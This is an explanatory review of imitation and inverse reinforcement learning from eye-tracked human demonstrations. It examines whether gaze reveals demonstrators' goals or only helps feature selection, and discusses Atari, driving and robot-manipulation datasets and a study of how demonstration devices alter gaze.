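# Imitation and reward learning from eye-tracked demonstrations in games, driving and robotics

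## Learning from demonstrations, and what eye movements could add

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. An ordinary recording pairs what the performer saw with what they did, such as the frames of a video game with the joystick movements, or the view through a windscreen with the steering and braking. An eye tracker adds the sequence of places where the performer looked, called the demonstrator gaze. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games, drive simulated cars and move robot arms, and they often report better performance with gaze than without. The reason for the improvement is harder to establish. The program might learn something from gaze about what the person wanted, or it might just use gaze to find the part of the picture that matters.

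### Copying actions and inferring goals

A policy is a rule that takes an observation $o$, such as a camera image, and returns an action $a$. A reward function expresses the goal by giving situations and actions numerical scores, and a good policy achieves a high total score over time. In a video game, the points on the screen can serve as the reward. Driving has no built-in score, and few people could write a formula that correctly trades off speed, comfort and pedestrian safety. Demonstrations avoid this problem because many people can show how to do a task even if they could not write a reward function for it.

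Behavioural cloning (BC) does without the reward altogether. It treats the demonstrations as ordinary training data for supervised learning and, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, it assumes that the expert acts optimally. From $N$ recorded pairs of observation and action, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest average error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(o_i), a_i)$$

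Here $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's. The usual choices are cross-entropy when the actions form a short list, such as joystick directions, and mean squared error when they vary continuously, such as a steering angle, as described in the paper on *GABRIL*, a method for adding gaze to BC (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025).

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a demonstrator's behaviour to infer the reward function they appear to pursue. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) first formalised the problem. Once a learner has a reward function, it can work out a new policy for a situation the demonstrator never met, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as the more generalisable of the two approaches. IRL needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person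 with a given reward would act. A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often, with some noise.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two purposes for which people use IRL. One is to build a program that imitates well, and for this the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator wanted, as long as it helps. The other is to learn a person's preferences, which the inferred reward then has to match. A gaze signal could be excellent for imitation and nearly useless for learning preferences.

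### What the actions leave open

A record of actions does not show which parts of the image the demonstrator was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car. If the training images show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, a network can fit the recordings very well by braking when the light is on. This policy fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking and stays dark until something else makes the car brake. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better despite having less information.

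This failure, called causal confusion, occurs when a cloned policy relies on a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues call it "causal misidentification". Intervening on a feature tests whether it causes the action. If somebody switched the dashboard light on by hand, the expert would keep driving, but the confused policy would brake. Ordinary training data contain no such interventions.

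Testing on held-out data usually does not reveal the problem, because the misleading correlation holds there too. De Haan and colleagues printed the previous action as a small symbol on the frames of Atari games and trained identical networks with and without it. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's held-out actions more accurately but scored lower when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment that compared policies with and without access to the car's recent path. The policy with access did better on held-out data, but it covered a distance of about 145 and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 269 and 3.4 for the other policy. Accuracy at predicting the demonstrator's actions is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy has picked the right features.

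The reward is also underdetermined. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) set a red plate and a yellow bowl on a table with a gap between them. They asked people to place a ladle to the left of the plate or, on another trial, to the right of the bowl. Both instructions put the ladle in the gap. A robot that sees only where the ladle ended up cannot tell which object mattered, so it would not know where to put the ladle if somebody moved the bowl.

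Another demonstration with the objects rearranged would resolve this case, but other ambiguities are harder to remove. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. For a class of problems that favour some randomness in the policy, they show that demonstrations under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. Recording more of the same behaviour in the same environment does not remove it.

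### Where people look while they work

Gaze could plausibly supply the missing information because human vision is uneven. The fovea, the patch of the retina that resolves fine detail, covers 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex, according to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022). To see something sharply, a person has to point the fovea at it. The eye therefore rests on one place for a fixation, typically 100 to 500 milliseconds, then jumps to the next in a rapid movement called a saccade. The image blurs during a saccade and the visual system suppresses it, so fixations are the periods when a person collects visual information, according to *Eye Movements* (Hayhoe, 2026).

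What people look at depends heavily on what they are doing. In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) filmed three people making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen and examined about 36,000 video frames individually. While people were handling an object, fewer than 5% of their fixations were on irrelevant parts of the scene. On average, their eyes reached an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign of manipulation and moved to the next one 0.61 seconds before their hands had finished. About a third of the fixations on objects had a clearly identifiable purpose, such as finding something for later, directing the hand, guiding a lid onto a kettle or checking the water level.

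Three tea-makers are a small sample, and making tea is a familiar routine. *Just-in-time* (Keshava, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues, 2024) tested a task without a familiar routine, in which volunteers sorted 16 coloured shapes on a virtual shelf. Gaze was again closely coupled to the actions, and people tended to look for each item when they needed it rather than memorise the shelf beforehand. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) discusses reward and uncertainty, rather than visual conspicuousness, as explanations for such patterns.

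Gaze is less closely tied to action when people are under mental load. Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, had people make tea and sandwiches while counting backwards, either by ones or by threes. Counting by threes increased the share of fixations on irrelevant objects. In two of the tea-making actions, it also cut the eye's average lead over the hand from 0.18 to 0.08 seconds. A demonstrator struggling with awkward controls may therefore produce noisier gaze data than a relaxed one.

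People also look at objects that matter to the task but not to the current step. *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior* (Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) examined glances that prepare for later steps, in people putting up a tent. Only 47% of these glances went to objects that mattered for the current subtask. A learner that pairs each frame's gaze with that frame's action will sometimes pair a look at the tent pegs with an action on the poles.

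An eye tracker also misses a good deal. People can attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention* explains that driving and cycling call for it because saccades and fixations take time, so a person who has many things to follow cannot look at each of them in turn. People rely heavily on peripheral vision in such tasks. Vater and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found that it could be enough for steering a car or climbing stairs. They conclude that eye movements alone are a poor basis for inferring what a person picked up from the periphery. A person can also keep a remembered object in mind without looking at it, so the gaze record may not show that the object matters.

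In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sensibly conclude that an object can matter without being fixated. They also treat a fixation as sufficient evidence that an object matters, which seems too strong. One of Land and colleagues' tea-makers looked out of the window while waiting for the tap water to warm up, and Hayhoe cautions that where people look may not matter much when a task is undemanding. Fixation is evidence of relevance, sometimes very good evidence, but a learner that ignores everything unfixated will lose information the demonstrator was using.

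### Information about the reward beyond the actions

Whether gaze reveals anything about the reward is a question about conditional probability. Let $R$ be the demonstrator's reward, $T$ the trajectory (the full record of states and actions) and $G$ the gaze recorded alongside it. Gaze adds information about the reward only if

$$P(R \mid T, G) \neq P(R \mid T)$$

for at least some of the gaze records that could occur. It is not enough for gaze to be correlated with the reward. It has to change what one should believe about the reward after the states and actions are already known. Bayes' rule shows what this requires:

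$$P(R \mid T, G) \propto P(G \mid T, R)\, P(R \mid T)$$

The last factor is the belief about the reward based on the trajectory alone. The other factor, $P(G \mid T, R)$, is the probability of the observed gaze for a person who has reward $R$ and behaves exactly as recorded. If this probability is the same for every reward that remains plausible, it cancels out and the gaze data do not change the belief.

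The ladle task meets the condition, at least in principle. Suppose that, before looking at gaze, the plate and the bowl are equally likely to be the object that mattered. Suppose also that people look longer at the plate in 80% of demonstrations when they care about the plate, and in 30% when they care about the bowl. With these invented numbers, one demonstration with more time on the plate raises the probability that the plate mattered from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. Saran and colleagues found a real effect in this direction. On average, people looked more at whichever object their instruction had named, even though the ladle ended up in roughly the same place.

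Suppose someone looks at a mug and picks it up half a second later. Before the hand moves, a robot could use the look to predict the grasp. But once the recording includes the grasp, the look may add nothing about why the person wanted the mug. The eye's lead over the hand is therefore weak evidence that gaze helps in learning rewards.

The answer also depends on how much trajectory data there is. Gaze that resolves the ambiguity in the ladle case after one demonstration would be redundant after ten with the plate and bowl in different positions. Inferring reward from gaze also requires a model of how gaze depends on reward, in addition to the model of how actions do. Skalse and Abate warn that a wrong behavioural model can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward, and a wrong model of gaze could do the same. A learner that reads the glance out of the window as a preference for windows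 changes its belief about the reward without making that belief more accurate.

### Three explanations for a higher score

Most experiments in this field train one policy with gaze data and one without, let both attempt the task, and compare game points, collisions or success rates. This is simpler than measuring a change in belief about the reward. If the policy trained with gaze does better, there are at least three possible reasons.

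- **Reward information.** Gaze resolves an ambiguity about the goal that the trajectory leaves open, as it could with the ladle.
- **Feature selection.** Gaze points the network to the parts of the image that the right action depends on. A driver who looks at the traffic light and ignores the dashboard gives the network a reason to prefer the light, even if everybody already agrees on what good driving is. Banayeeanzade and colleagues build their method on this idea. Their analysis assumes that changes in the misleading features leave gaze unaffected, though they acknowledge that experts do get distracted.
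- **Regularisation.** The extra training signal keeps the network from fitting accidents of a small dataset, whatever the content of the signal. A map that favours the middle of the screen might do as well.

The boundary between reward information and feature selection is not perfectly sharp. In the ladle task, learning which object is relevant is learning about the reward, because the candidate rewards differ only in the object they refer to. In the brake-light case, the goal is clear, and gaze only corrects what the network learns about how the driver pursues it. A useful test is to imagine an observer who understands the images perfectly and has seen the whole trajectory. Gaze carries reward information if it would still change this observer's mind about the goal, and it selects features if it would help only a network that cannot yet recognize a traffic light.

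Any of these, alone or in combination, could produce a higher score. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), for example, offers an interpretation that its comparison can't establish. It studies vision-language-action models, pretrained robot policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. In one experiment, a policy trained with gaze beat a baseline trained without it, and the paper takes the gap to suggest that human attention encodes valuable information about task-relevant features. That may well be right, but a generic regularising effect would produce a gap too. The gaze in this experiment came from people watching videos of the task, so it is also poor evidence about a demonstrator's private goals.

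Other differences between methods can also confound a comparison. Saran, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the gain from an earlier method, which feeds gaze maps into the policy, came from its larger number of trainable parameters and its access to gaze during play. Some methods address causal confusion without gaze. OREO, for example, hides randomly chosen objects from the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that adding their gaze-based term to OREO improves it further. This is some evidence that gaze contributes something that random masking does not, but the improvement could also come from combining two regularisers.

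Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has the same difficulty as behavioral cloning (BC). A network that learns a reward from game frames also has to find the ball on the screen, and gaze can help it do so without revealing anything about what the player values. If adding gaze makes the inferred reward more accurate, the improvement may therefore come from better vision alone.

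## Eye-tracked demonstration datasets in games, driving and robotics

Gaze can be evidence of a demonstrator's reasons only if it is the demonstrator's own, and even then it depends on what that person could see and how long they had to look. Some researchers tracked the person playing, driving or operating the robot, while others tracked people watching a video of someone else's driving. Some slowed the task down, discarded recordings of distracted players or told people where to look. These choices all affect the gaze data before researchers apply a learning method.

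### Atari games, with and without pauses

*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2020) contains 117 hours of four people playing 20 Atari games, with 7,937,159 actions and about 329 million usable gaze samples. The players were amateurs who already knew the games. They sat about 79 cm from the screen while an EyeLink 1000, a laboratory eye tracker, measured their eye position 1,000 times a second. The researchers calibrated the tracker with 16 points on the screen before each 15-minute trial and used the same points afterwards to check its accuracy. Over 471 trials, the average error was 0.40 degrees of visual angle, or 0.56 cm on a screen 64.6 cm wide. Many important objects in Atari games are small, so a less accurate tracker could easily record a look at a missile as a look at the ship beside it.

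In Atari-HEAD, the game stops at every frame until the player presses a key. If the player holds a key down, the game runs continuously at 20 frames a second, a third of the normal 60.

One reason for this rule is that people take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to catch a ball. At full speed, a player who sees that the paddle should go left might press the key 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, later. The recording then pairs "left" with the wrong image, and a BC policy learns from that pair. If the game waits for the player, each action is recorded with the image that prompted it.

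Pausing the game also gives players time to look around the screen. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. At full speed, the player was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken, too soon for another eye movement. With the game paused, the player can look at both cars. In Frostbite, a player looked at a simple frame for 217 milliseconds with a single fixation, and at a complicated one for 1,158 milliseconds with a sequence of eye movements.

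The players scored highly under these conditions, averaging about 440 points in Breakout, compared with about 32 for the human players in an earlier study, and 38,715 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,367. In longer sessions of up to two hours, they matched or beat the community world record in eight games. They had an advantage because the other players had no pauses, but their scores still show that the actions in the dataset are mostly good.

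Most of Atari-HEAD is probably slow-motion play with occasional pauses to think. Dividing 117 hours by 7.9 million actions gives about 53 milliseconds per frame, barely more than the 50 milliseconds a frame lasts in continuous play at 20 frames a second. The pauses still have a disproportionate effect on the gaze data, because a frame in continuous play comes with about 50 gaze samples, whereas the long Frostbite decision would produce more than 1,000. Anyone who pools samples from neighbouring frames has to decide whether that frame should count twenty times as much as the others.

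The pause gives players an unnatural amount of time to look around. At full speed, a player who looks at an enemy cannot also look at a bonus item, and has to leave one of them to peripheral vision. That choice might reveal something about the player's priorities. With the pause, the player can look at both. This should make the gaze record a more complete list of the relevant objects, which helps a network select features, but it also puts less pressure on the player to rank them.

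Decision times might make up for part of this loss. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that players take longer and make more eye movements on frames that could lead to a large reward or penalty, and on frames that need sophisticated planning. A long decision time could therefore mean that a lot was at stake or just that the next move was hard to work out.

*Atari-HEAD* (2019), the download page for the data, lists the action, decision time, gaze positions and game reward recorded for each frame. Because the reward is recorded, researchers who infer a reward from actions and gaze can compare it with the points the player earned.

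Banayeeanzade and colleagues decided against using Atari-HEAD for their GABRIL experiments after plain BC performed poorly on it in preliminary tests, which they took as a possible sign that the players were suboptimal. They recorded 1,160 minutes (about 19 hours) of play themselves across 15 games, 11 of which are also in Atari-HEAD. A GP3 HD tracker under the monitor recorded the players' gaze. Each game ran continuously at a rate the player found comfortable, between 10 and 20 frames a second.

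These rates count recorded steps. The researchers used a frame skip of four, which normally means that each step advances the game by four original frames. If so, the games ran at roughly 40 to 80 original frames a second, close to their normal speed. Players would have had to look and react much as they do at home, so the data would again include the reaction delay that Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove. A reaction time of 250 to 300 milliseconds spans two and a half to six recorded steps.

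Poor play seems an unlikely explanation for the trouble with Atari-HEAD, given the scores. Strong demonstrators can also produce weak clones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues kept only recordings in which the player did better than the best reinforcement-learning policies from earlier work, yet plain BC trained on those recordings averaged 6.8 points in Breakout. Different game settings may be part of the problem. The GABRIL games used "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action on a quarter of the steps, whatever the player presses. A policy cloned from careful, frame-by-frame play might cope badly with that. The preliminary tests appear only in a footnote, without scores, so the cause remains unclear.

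The GABRIL researchers told players to look only at the monitor and discarded every episode in which a player got distracted or played badly. This is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but the researchers' assumption that misleading features don't affect gaze will hold better in these recordings than in ones that include distracted play. Players saw the game at full-screen resolution, while the stored images are greyscale and only 84 pixels on a side, so a player may have been looking at a detail that is barely visible in the network's input.

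### Drivers and people watching driving videos

Gaze data from drivers on real roads is scarce. *CoCAtt* (2021), which introduces a simulator dataset, lists four popular public datasets of driver attention, and only one, DR(eye)VE, was recorded in a moving car. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes that dataset. Eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses in towns, in the countryside and on motorways, by day and by night and in different weather, producing 74 five-minute sequences, or 555,000 frames.

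The glasses tracked the driver's pupils 60 times a second and filmed the view in front of the driver's face, while a second camera fixed to the roof filmed the road. Because the glasses moved with the driver's head, the researchers matched visual landmarks between the two videos to project each gaze point onto the roof camera's image. The accompanying data include the car's position, speed and course, but the researchers do not list pedal or steering-wheel positions, so one has to estimate the driver's actions from the car's motion. This would be a bigger problem for cloning the driving than it is for the project's own purpose, which was to predict where drivers look.

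For most of the time, the drivers looked towards the point where the road vanishes into the distance. To find the exceptions, Palazzi and colleagues picked out stretches where the driver's gaze correlated poorly with the average for that sequence. These made up about 20% of the frames, and human annotators sorted them into four groups:

- **Acting:** the driver looked away from the usual place in order to do something, such as turn or overtake.
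- **Inattentive:** the driver looked at something unrelated to driving, such as an advertisement.
- **Subjective:** the driver's own experience explained the look.
- **Errors:** the tracker or the later processing had failed.

The example for the subjective group is a road sign, which may interest a driver new to the road but not one who drives there every day. Both drivers might have the same goals and drive the same way. Their gaze differs because of what they know, so a learner that interpreted the look at the sign as a preference would be wrong. The labels also need some caution, because *CoCAtt* points out that the annotators judged from the recording whether the driver was looking at driving-related objects, which does not directly measure the driver's state of mind.

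DR(eye)VE has only one person's gaze for each frame, because two drivers cannot be in the same place at the same moment. *DADA-2000* (2019), which presents a dataset of accident videos, reports that DR(eye)VE also contains very few critical situations, and according to *CoCAtt*, its frames show about one other car on average. Recording many near-collisions from behind the wheel would take a very long time, and staging them would be dangerous.

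*Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) deals with this by moving the eye tracking into a laboratory. For its dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive Attention (BDD-A), 45 people with more than a year's driving experience watched videos recorded from other people's cars. All 1,232 videos include braking in a busy area. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, reports that a car counted as braking if it slowed by more than 1 metre per second squared or its speed fell below 2 metres per second. According to *CoCAtt*, the researchers asked participants to imagine they were driving. *DADA-2000* uses a similar laboratory procedure with videos of real accidents.

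BDD-A thus records people watching video who were not driving and faced no danger, and the survey notes that a laboratory cannot fully reproduce how drivers respond in traffic. To test the difference, the BDD-A researchers showed DR(eye)VE videos to laboratory participants and compared their gaze maps with those of the original drivers. The drivers' maps highlighted significantly fewer objects relevant to driving. The researchers suggest that one driver's eye movements may not reveal everything that demands attention, or that the laboratory participants may also have looked at things that did not matter for driving. Gaze maps that combine several viewers also tend to cover more objects than one driver's map, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of being at the wheel.

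For inferring the driver's reasons, there is a more basic problem. In BDD-A, the driving comes from one person and the gaze from another. The driver had the reward $R$ and produced the trajectory $T$. The watcher produced the gaze, $G_w$, after seeing only the video, which is already part of $T$. Unless the watcher knew something else about that driver,

$$P(G_w \mid T, R) = P(G_w \mid T)$$

and the gaze cancels out of Bayes' rule. Suppose a driver slows down and scans the street names because she is looking for a turning. A watcher has no idea where she is going, and may well look at the car in front instead.

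This argument assumes that the learner already has a model of what drivers in general care about. A network that has not been trained on traffic lacks one. Watchers can teach it that a child at the kerb deserves more attention than a shop window, because they are drivers themselves and share most of the original driver's concerns. This knowledge could be very useful for selecting features, or even as a starting assumption about what people want on the road, but it cannot show why a particular driver took a particular action.

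The driving half of the GABRIL recordings is the only one of the three driving datasets that pairs a full record of the driver's controls with the same driver's gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and stored their gaze, steering angle, throttle and brake, and the view from a front camera. They collected 20 demonstrations for each of 10 driving tasks, for a total of 200 demonstrations and 71 minutes of driving, or about 21 seconds per demonstration.

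A simulator also lets several people drive the same scenario, which Palazzi and colleagues could not arrange on the road. They decided against a simulator because of evidence that people have a lower mental load in controlled experiments than in real traffic, and look in different places as a result. Banayeeanzade and colleagues started from a benchmark of 44 driving tasks and selected a varied subset with the highest potential for causal confusion. That suits a test of a remedy for causal confusion, but gaze may help less on an ordinary drive. They also kept only demonstrations that reached the end without a collision, so the data contain no crashes.

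Another limitation of driving gaze is that much of it can be predicted without an eye tracker. In *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that their simulator driver mostly looked at the centre of the image. A fixed central blob had a correlation of 0.70 with the recorded gaze maps on the training tracks and 0.76 on new tracks. The informative part of the data is the driver's looks away from the centre, which are relatively few.

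### Robot operators and the views they saw

People usually demonstrate a manipulation task by operating the robot themselves, so the recorded gaze is that of the person the robot will imitate. Four datasets record operators' gaze on real robots. *HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) recorded people using a joystick to guide a robot arm towards food. *Multi-task real-robot data with gaze attention for dual-arm fine manipulation* (Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2024) covered delicate tasks such as picking up coins, threading needles and peeling bananas. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) released GAZEMANI, a set of two-armed tasks that includes folding a towel and catching a rolling ball. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range of everyday tasks, from opening a rice cooker to placing a syringe on a tray.

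| Dataset | Demonstrations | Average length | Total time | What the operator looked at | Eye tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONIC, by Newman and colleagues | 480 trials of one task | 37.5 s | 5 hours | The robot itself | Glasses, 120 Hz |
| Dual-arm data, by Kim and colleagues | 224,210 episodes in 11 task groups | 2.4 s | 150 hours | The robot's stereo camera, in a headset | In the headset, 120 Hz |
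| GAZEMANI, by Zhou and colleagues | 1,200 demonstrations of 6 tasks | 19 s | 6.4 hours | The robot's head camera, in a headset | In the headset, 30 Hz |
| GazeAct, by Pani and colleagues | 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks | 30 s | About 100 hours | One of three robot cameras, on a screen | By the screen, 300 Hz |

Demonstration counts alone are misleading. Kim and colleagues count each step separately, so picking up a nut and putting it on a plate makes two episodes. Their dataset has almost 19 times as many demonstrations as GazeAct but only about one and a half times as many hours. Splitting the recordings into such short episodes may also separate gaze from the step it belongs to. If robot operators look ahead by about 0.6 seconds, as Land and colleagues' tea-makers did, they may spend the last quarter of a 2.4-second episode looking at an object from the next one.

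Diversity is another reason not to judge a dataset by its size. In GazeAct, 20 operators each demonstrated all 40 tasks 15 times, so a learner can separate what people generally look at from one person's habits. HARMONIC has 24 participants, all new to the task, but they only positioned a fork over marshmallows.

#### Matching gaze to the robot's cameras

A camera-based robot policy takes images from the robot's cameras as input, so the gaze data used to train it must refer to those images. HARMONIC records gaze in the view of a camera on the participant's glasses, which moves with the head and isn't available to the robot. This suits the dataset's main purpose, research on human intentions, but researchers would have to map the gaze onto the robot's camera images before using it to train such a policy.

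Kim and colleagues show the operator the robot's own camera view in a headset, so the headset's eye tracker gives gaze coordinates directly on that view and they need no translation. However, the tracker made significant errors near the edges of the image, and a T-shirt fills most of the frame, including the edges. As a result, the gaze-prediction network failed, and so did the robot's attempts to fold the shirt. The dataset has 23,898 T-shirt episodes, but the researchers left the task out of their results.

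In GAZEMANI, the headset displays the robot's fisheye image on a virtual sphere around the operator. The tracker gives the direction of the operator's gaze, and Zhou and colleagues calculate where it meets the sphere and map that point to a pixel in the original image. They also smooth the gaze path to reduce measurement noise. The robot also has a camera on each wrist, but the gaze is mapped only to the head camera's image.

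Pani and colleagues wanted gaze data for every camera. Their operators used ALOHA, a rig in which a person moves two "leader" arms and two "follower" arms copy the movements. The operators watched a screen that showed one view at a time, and they could switch between the left wrist camera, the right wrist camera and a fixed camera above. The dataset records which view was on display, which is informative in itself because an operator who switches to the left wrist camera has decided that something there is worth seeing.

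The researchers transfer a gaze point to the other cameras by using depth measurements to locate it in three dimensions, projecting it into each of the other views and then correcting it by matching visual details. In 300 frames checked by hand, the average error was 1.36 patches (the small squares into which the policy divides an image), compared with 2.57 using geometry alone. The transfer can fail when an arm blocks the view or the cameras do not overlap enough. In five representative tasks, it succeeded for 79.4% of the left-wrist camera targets and 71.0% of the right-wrist ones. For the rest, the method assumes that the operator was looking at the centre of the image, so those targets contain no human gaze data.

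Pani and colleagues also collected gaze for LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, but from participants who watched demonstrations on a screen. The argument about BDD-A applies to these recordings too. Only the real-robot part of GazeAct contains gaze from the people who performed the task.

#### What the operators wanted

In three of the four datasets, a verbal instruction states the goal. Kim and colleagues' instructions specify the object, the action and the arm to use, as in "grasp nut with right white gripper". An operator may still choose which of several nuts to pick up first, but gaze can reveal little else about the purpose of the movement. GAZEMANI has a single instruction for each of five tasks, and the instruction for the sixth specifies whether to stack the red bowls or the yellow ones. Gaze toward the red bowls therefore adds no information about the goal.

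In HARMONIC, participants chose among three marshmallows. They steered a fork to a position above the one they wanted and pressed a button, and the robot then speared the marshmallow and served it. Gaze may well show which marshmallow a person wants while the fork is still moving, but the fork's final position shows the choice even without gaze data.

The exceptions are the trials in which the robot helped. The arm's movement combined the participant's command $u$ with the robot's own suggestion $a$:

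$$a_{\text{applied}} = (1-\gamma)\,u + \gamma\,a$$

Newman and colleagues set the assistance level $\gamma$ to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and each participant completed five trials at each value. Participants had full control only in the 120 trials with $\gamma = 0$. A policy cloned from the arm's movements in the other 360 would partly copy the assistance algorithm. When $\gamma = 1$, the robot infers the goal from the joystick and then moves by itself. If it infers the wrong goal, the fork's final position no longer shows what the person wanted, but a look at another marshmallow might. The dataset also includes the joystick commands, so gaze would have to provide information that the commands don't. HARMONIC's assisted trials are still a more promising source of information about the goal than a much larger set of demonstrations that all follow explicit instructions.

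GAZEMANI shows how far ahead operators look. When they cleared a table, their gaze settled near the next object a median of 1.67 seconds before the gripper closed on it, and near the place where the object would go a median of 0.93 seconds before the gripper opened. At 30 frames a second, gaze can therefore be on an object for about 50 frames before the robot grasps it.

In the ball-catching task, operators looked at the place where they would meet the ball about 0.95 seconds before they began to move the arm, and the ball arrived there about 0.54 seconds after the movement began. They were therefore looking at that spot for about a second and a half before the ball reached it. Such early gaze could help a policy that has to act before the ball arrives, but the operator's goal was to catch the ball all along.

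### How the demonstration device changes gaze

Most of what psychologists know about gaze and action comes from people using their own hands. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, tested whether this knowledge also applies when people use devices that record robot demonstrations. Participants did the same task throughout, picking up a fork or a spoon and placing it in a cup or on a knife rest.

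About half of the sixteen participants had never used such a device before. Eight compared ways of controlling the gripper by doing the task with their bare hands, a hand-held robot gripper, an ALOHA leader arm that they moved directly, and the full leader–follower rig, in which a separate robot did the work at a distance. The other eight always used their own hands but viewed the scene directly, through a headset with a first-person view, and through a headset with a view from above. Half of each group used the devices in reverse order. Everyone practised until they could do the task without dropping anything, then recorded eight episodes with each device.

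To measure the effect, the researchers compared two distances. For each episode $k$, they calculated the average distance from the gaze point to the task object, $\bar d_k(g,o)$, and to the hand or gripper, $\bar d_k(g,e)$. The task object was the fork or spoon during picking and its destination during placing. The goal-to-control gaze ratio (GCR) is the share of the $N$ episodes in which gaze was closer to the object:

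$$\mathrm{GCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(\bar d_k(g,o) < \bar d_k(g,e)\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The ratio would be near 1 for a person who always watches the cup while placing the fork, and near 0 for a person who watches the gripper.

The control device had a large effect on this ratio (p < 0.001, partial eta squared 0.70). During picking, the ratio was significantly lower with the leader–follower rig than with each of the other three devices. During placing, it was significantly lower with the rig than with bare hands or the leader arm. Ishida and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because people can feel where their own hand is but have to watch a robot arm. Participants' workload ratings on a standard questionnaire also differed between every pair of devices.

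The view also affected the ratio (p < 0.01), which was lower with the view from above than with the first-person headset view. This is fairly encouraging for datasets that use a first-person headset, although these participants used their own hands, whereas Kim and colleagues' and Zhou and colleagues' operators controlled robot arms.

Ishida and colleagues then tested whether the differences affect a trained robot. They used gaze data from each of the four control devices, but took all the robot demonstrations from the leader–follower rig. For each gaze source, they trained a gaze predictor and used it to estimate where a person would look in the demonstration images. They kept the area around the predicted point clear and blended the rest of the image with fractal patterns so the policy would learn to ignore it. They trained separate policies for picking up the fork and for placing it in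 the cup, and tested each 16 times in the familiar scene and 16 times with unfamiliar distracting objects. The success rates were as follows.

| Source of gaze | Picking, familiar scene | Placing, familiar scene | Picking, with distractors | Placing, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Bare hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
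| Leader arm | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader–follower rig | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The policy using gaze from bare-handed demonstrations outperformed the policy without gaze in every column. Over all 64 trials, it succeeded 52 times, compared with 31 without gaze and 6 with gaze from the leader–follower rig. With 16 trials per cell, some of the gaps could be due to chance, such as 12 successes against 7 for picking in the familiar scene. But the policy using leader–follower gaze failed too often and too consistently for chance to explain it.

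The ratio does not explain the whole pattern. During placing, people looked at the destination significantly more with the leader arm than with the leader–follower rig, but the policy with leader-arm gaze did much worse than the one without gaze in the familiar scene. Gaze from the hand-held gripper worked as well as bare-handed gaze for picking but failed badly for placing. Another possible cause, according to Ishida and colleagues, is that gaze is harder to predict when people divide it among several things. Poor predictions could ruin a policy even if the original gaze was informative.

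The training method also relies heavily on gaze, because it covers everything outside a clear area around the gaze point with patterns. When an operator watches the gripper, the patterns can obscure the fork that the robot is supposed to pick up. Seeing the gripper clearly helps the robot little, since it can already measure the gripper's position. A method that only biases the network towards the gaze point might still work with the same data. Pani and colleagues also recorded their operators on a leader–follower rig, and they report higher success with gaze than without it, so gaze from such a rig evidently has some value.

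In the study, gaze changed with the device even though the goal stayed the same. A learner that infers rewards from gaze therefore needs to model how gaze depends on the device as well as on the reward. Otherwise, if it learned from bare-handed demonstrations that people look at what they want, it could conclude from a leader–follower recording that the operator cares about the gripper.

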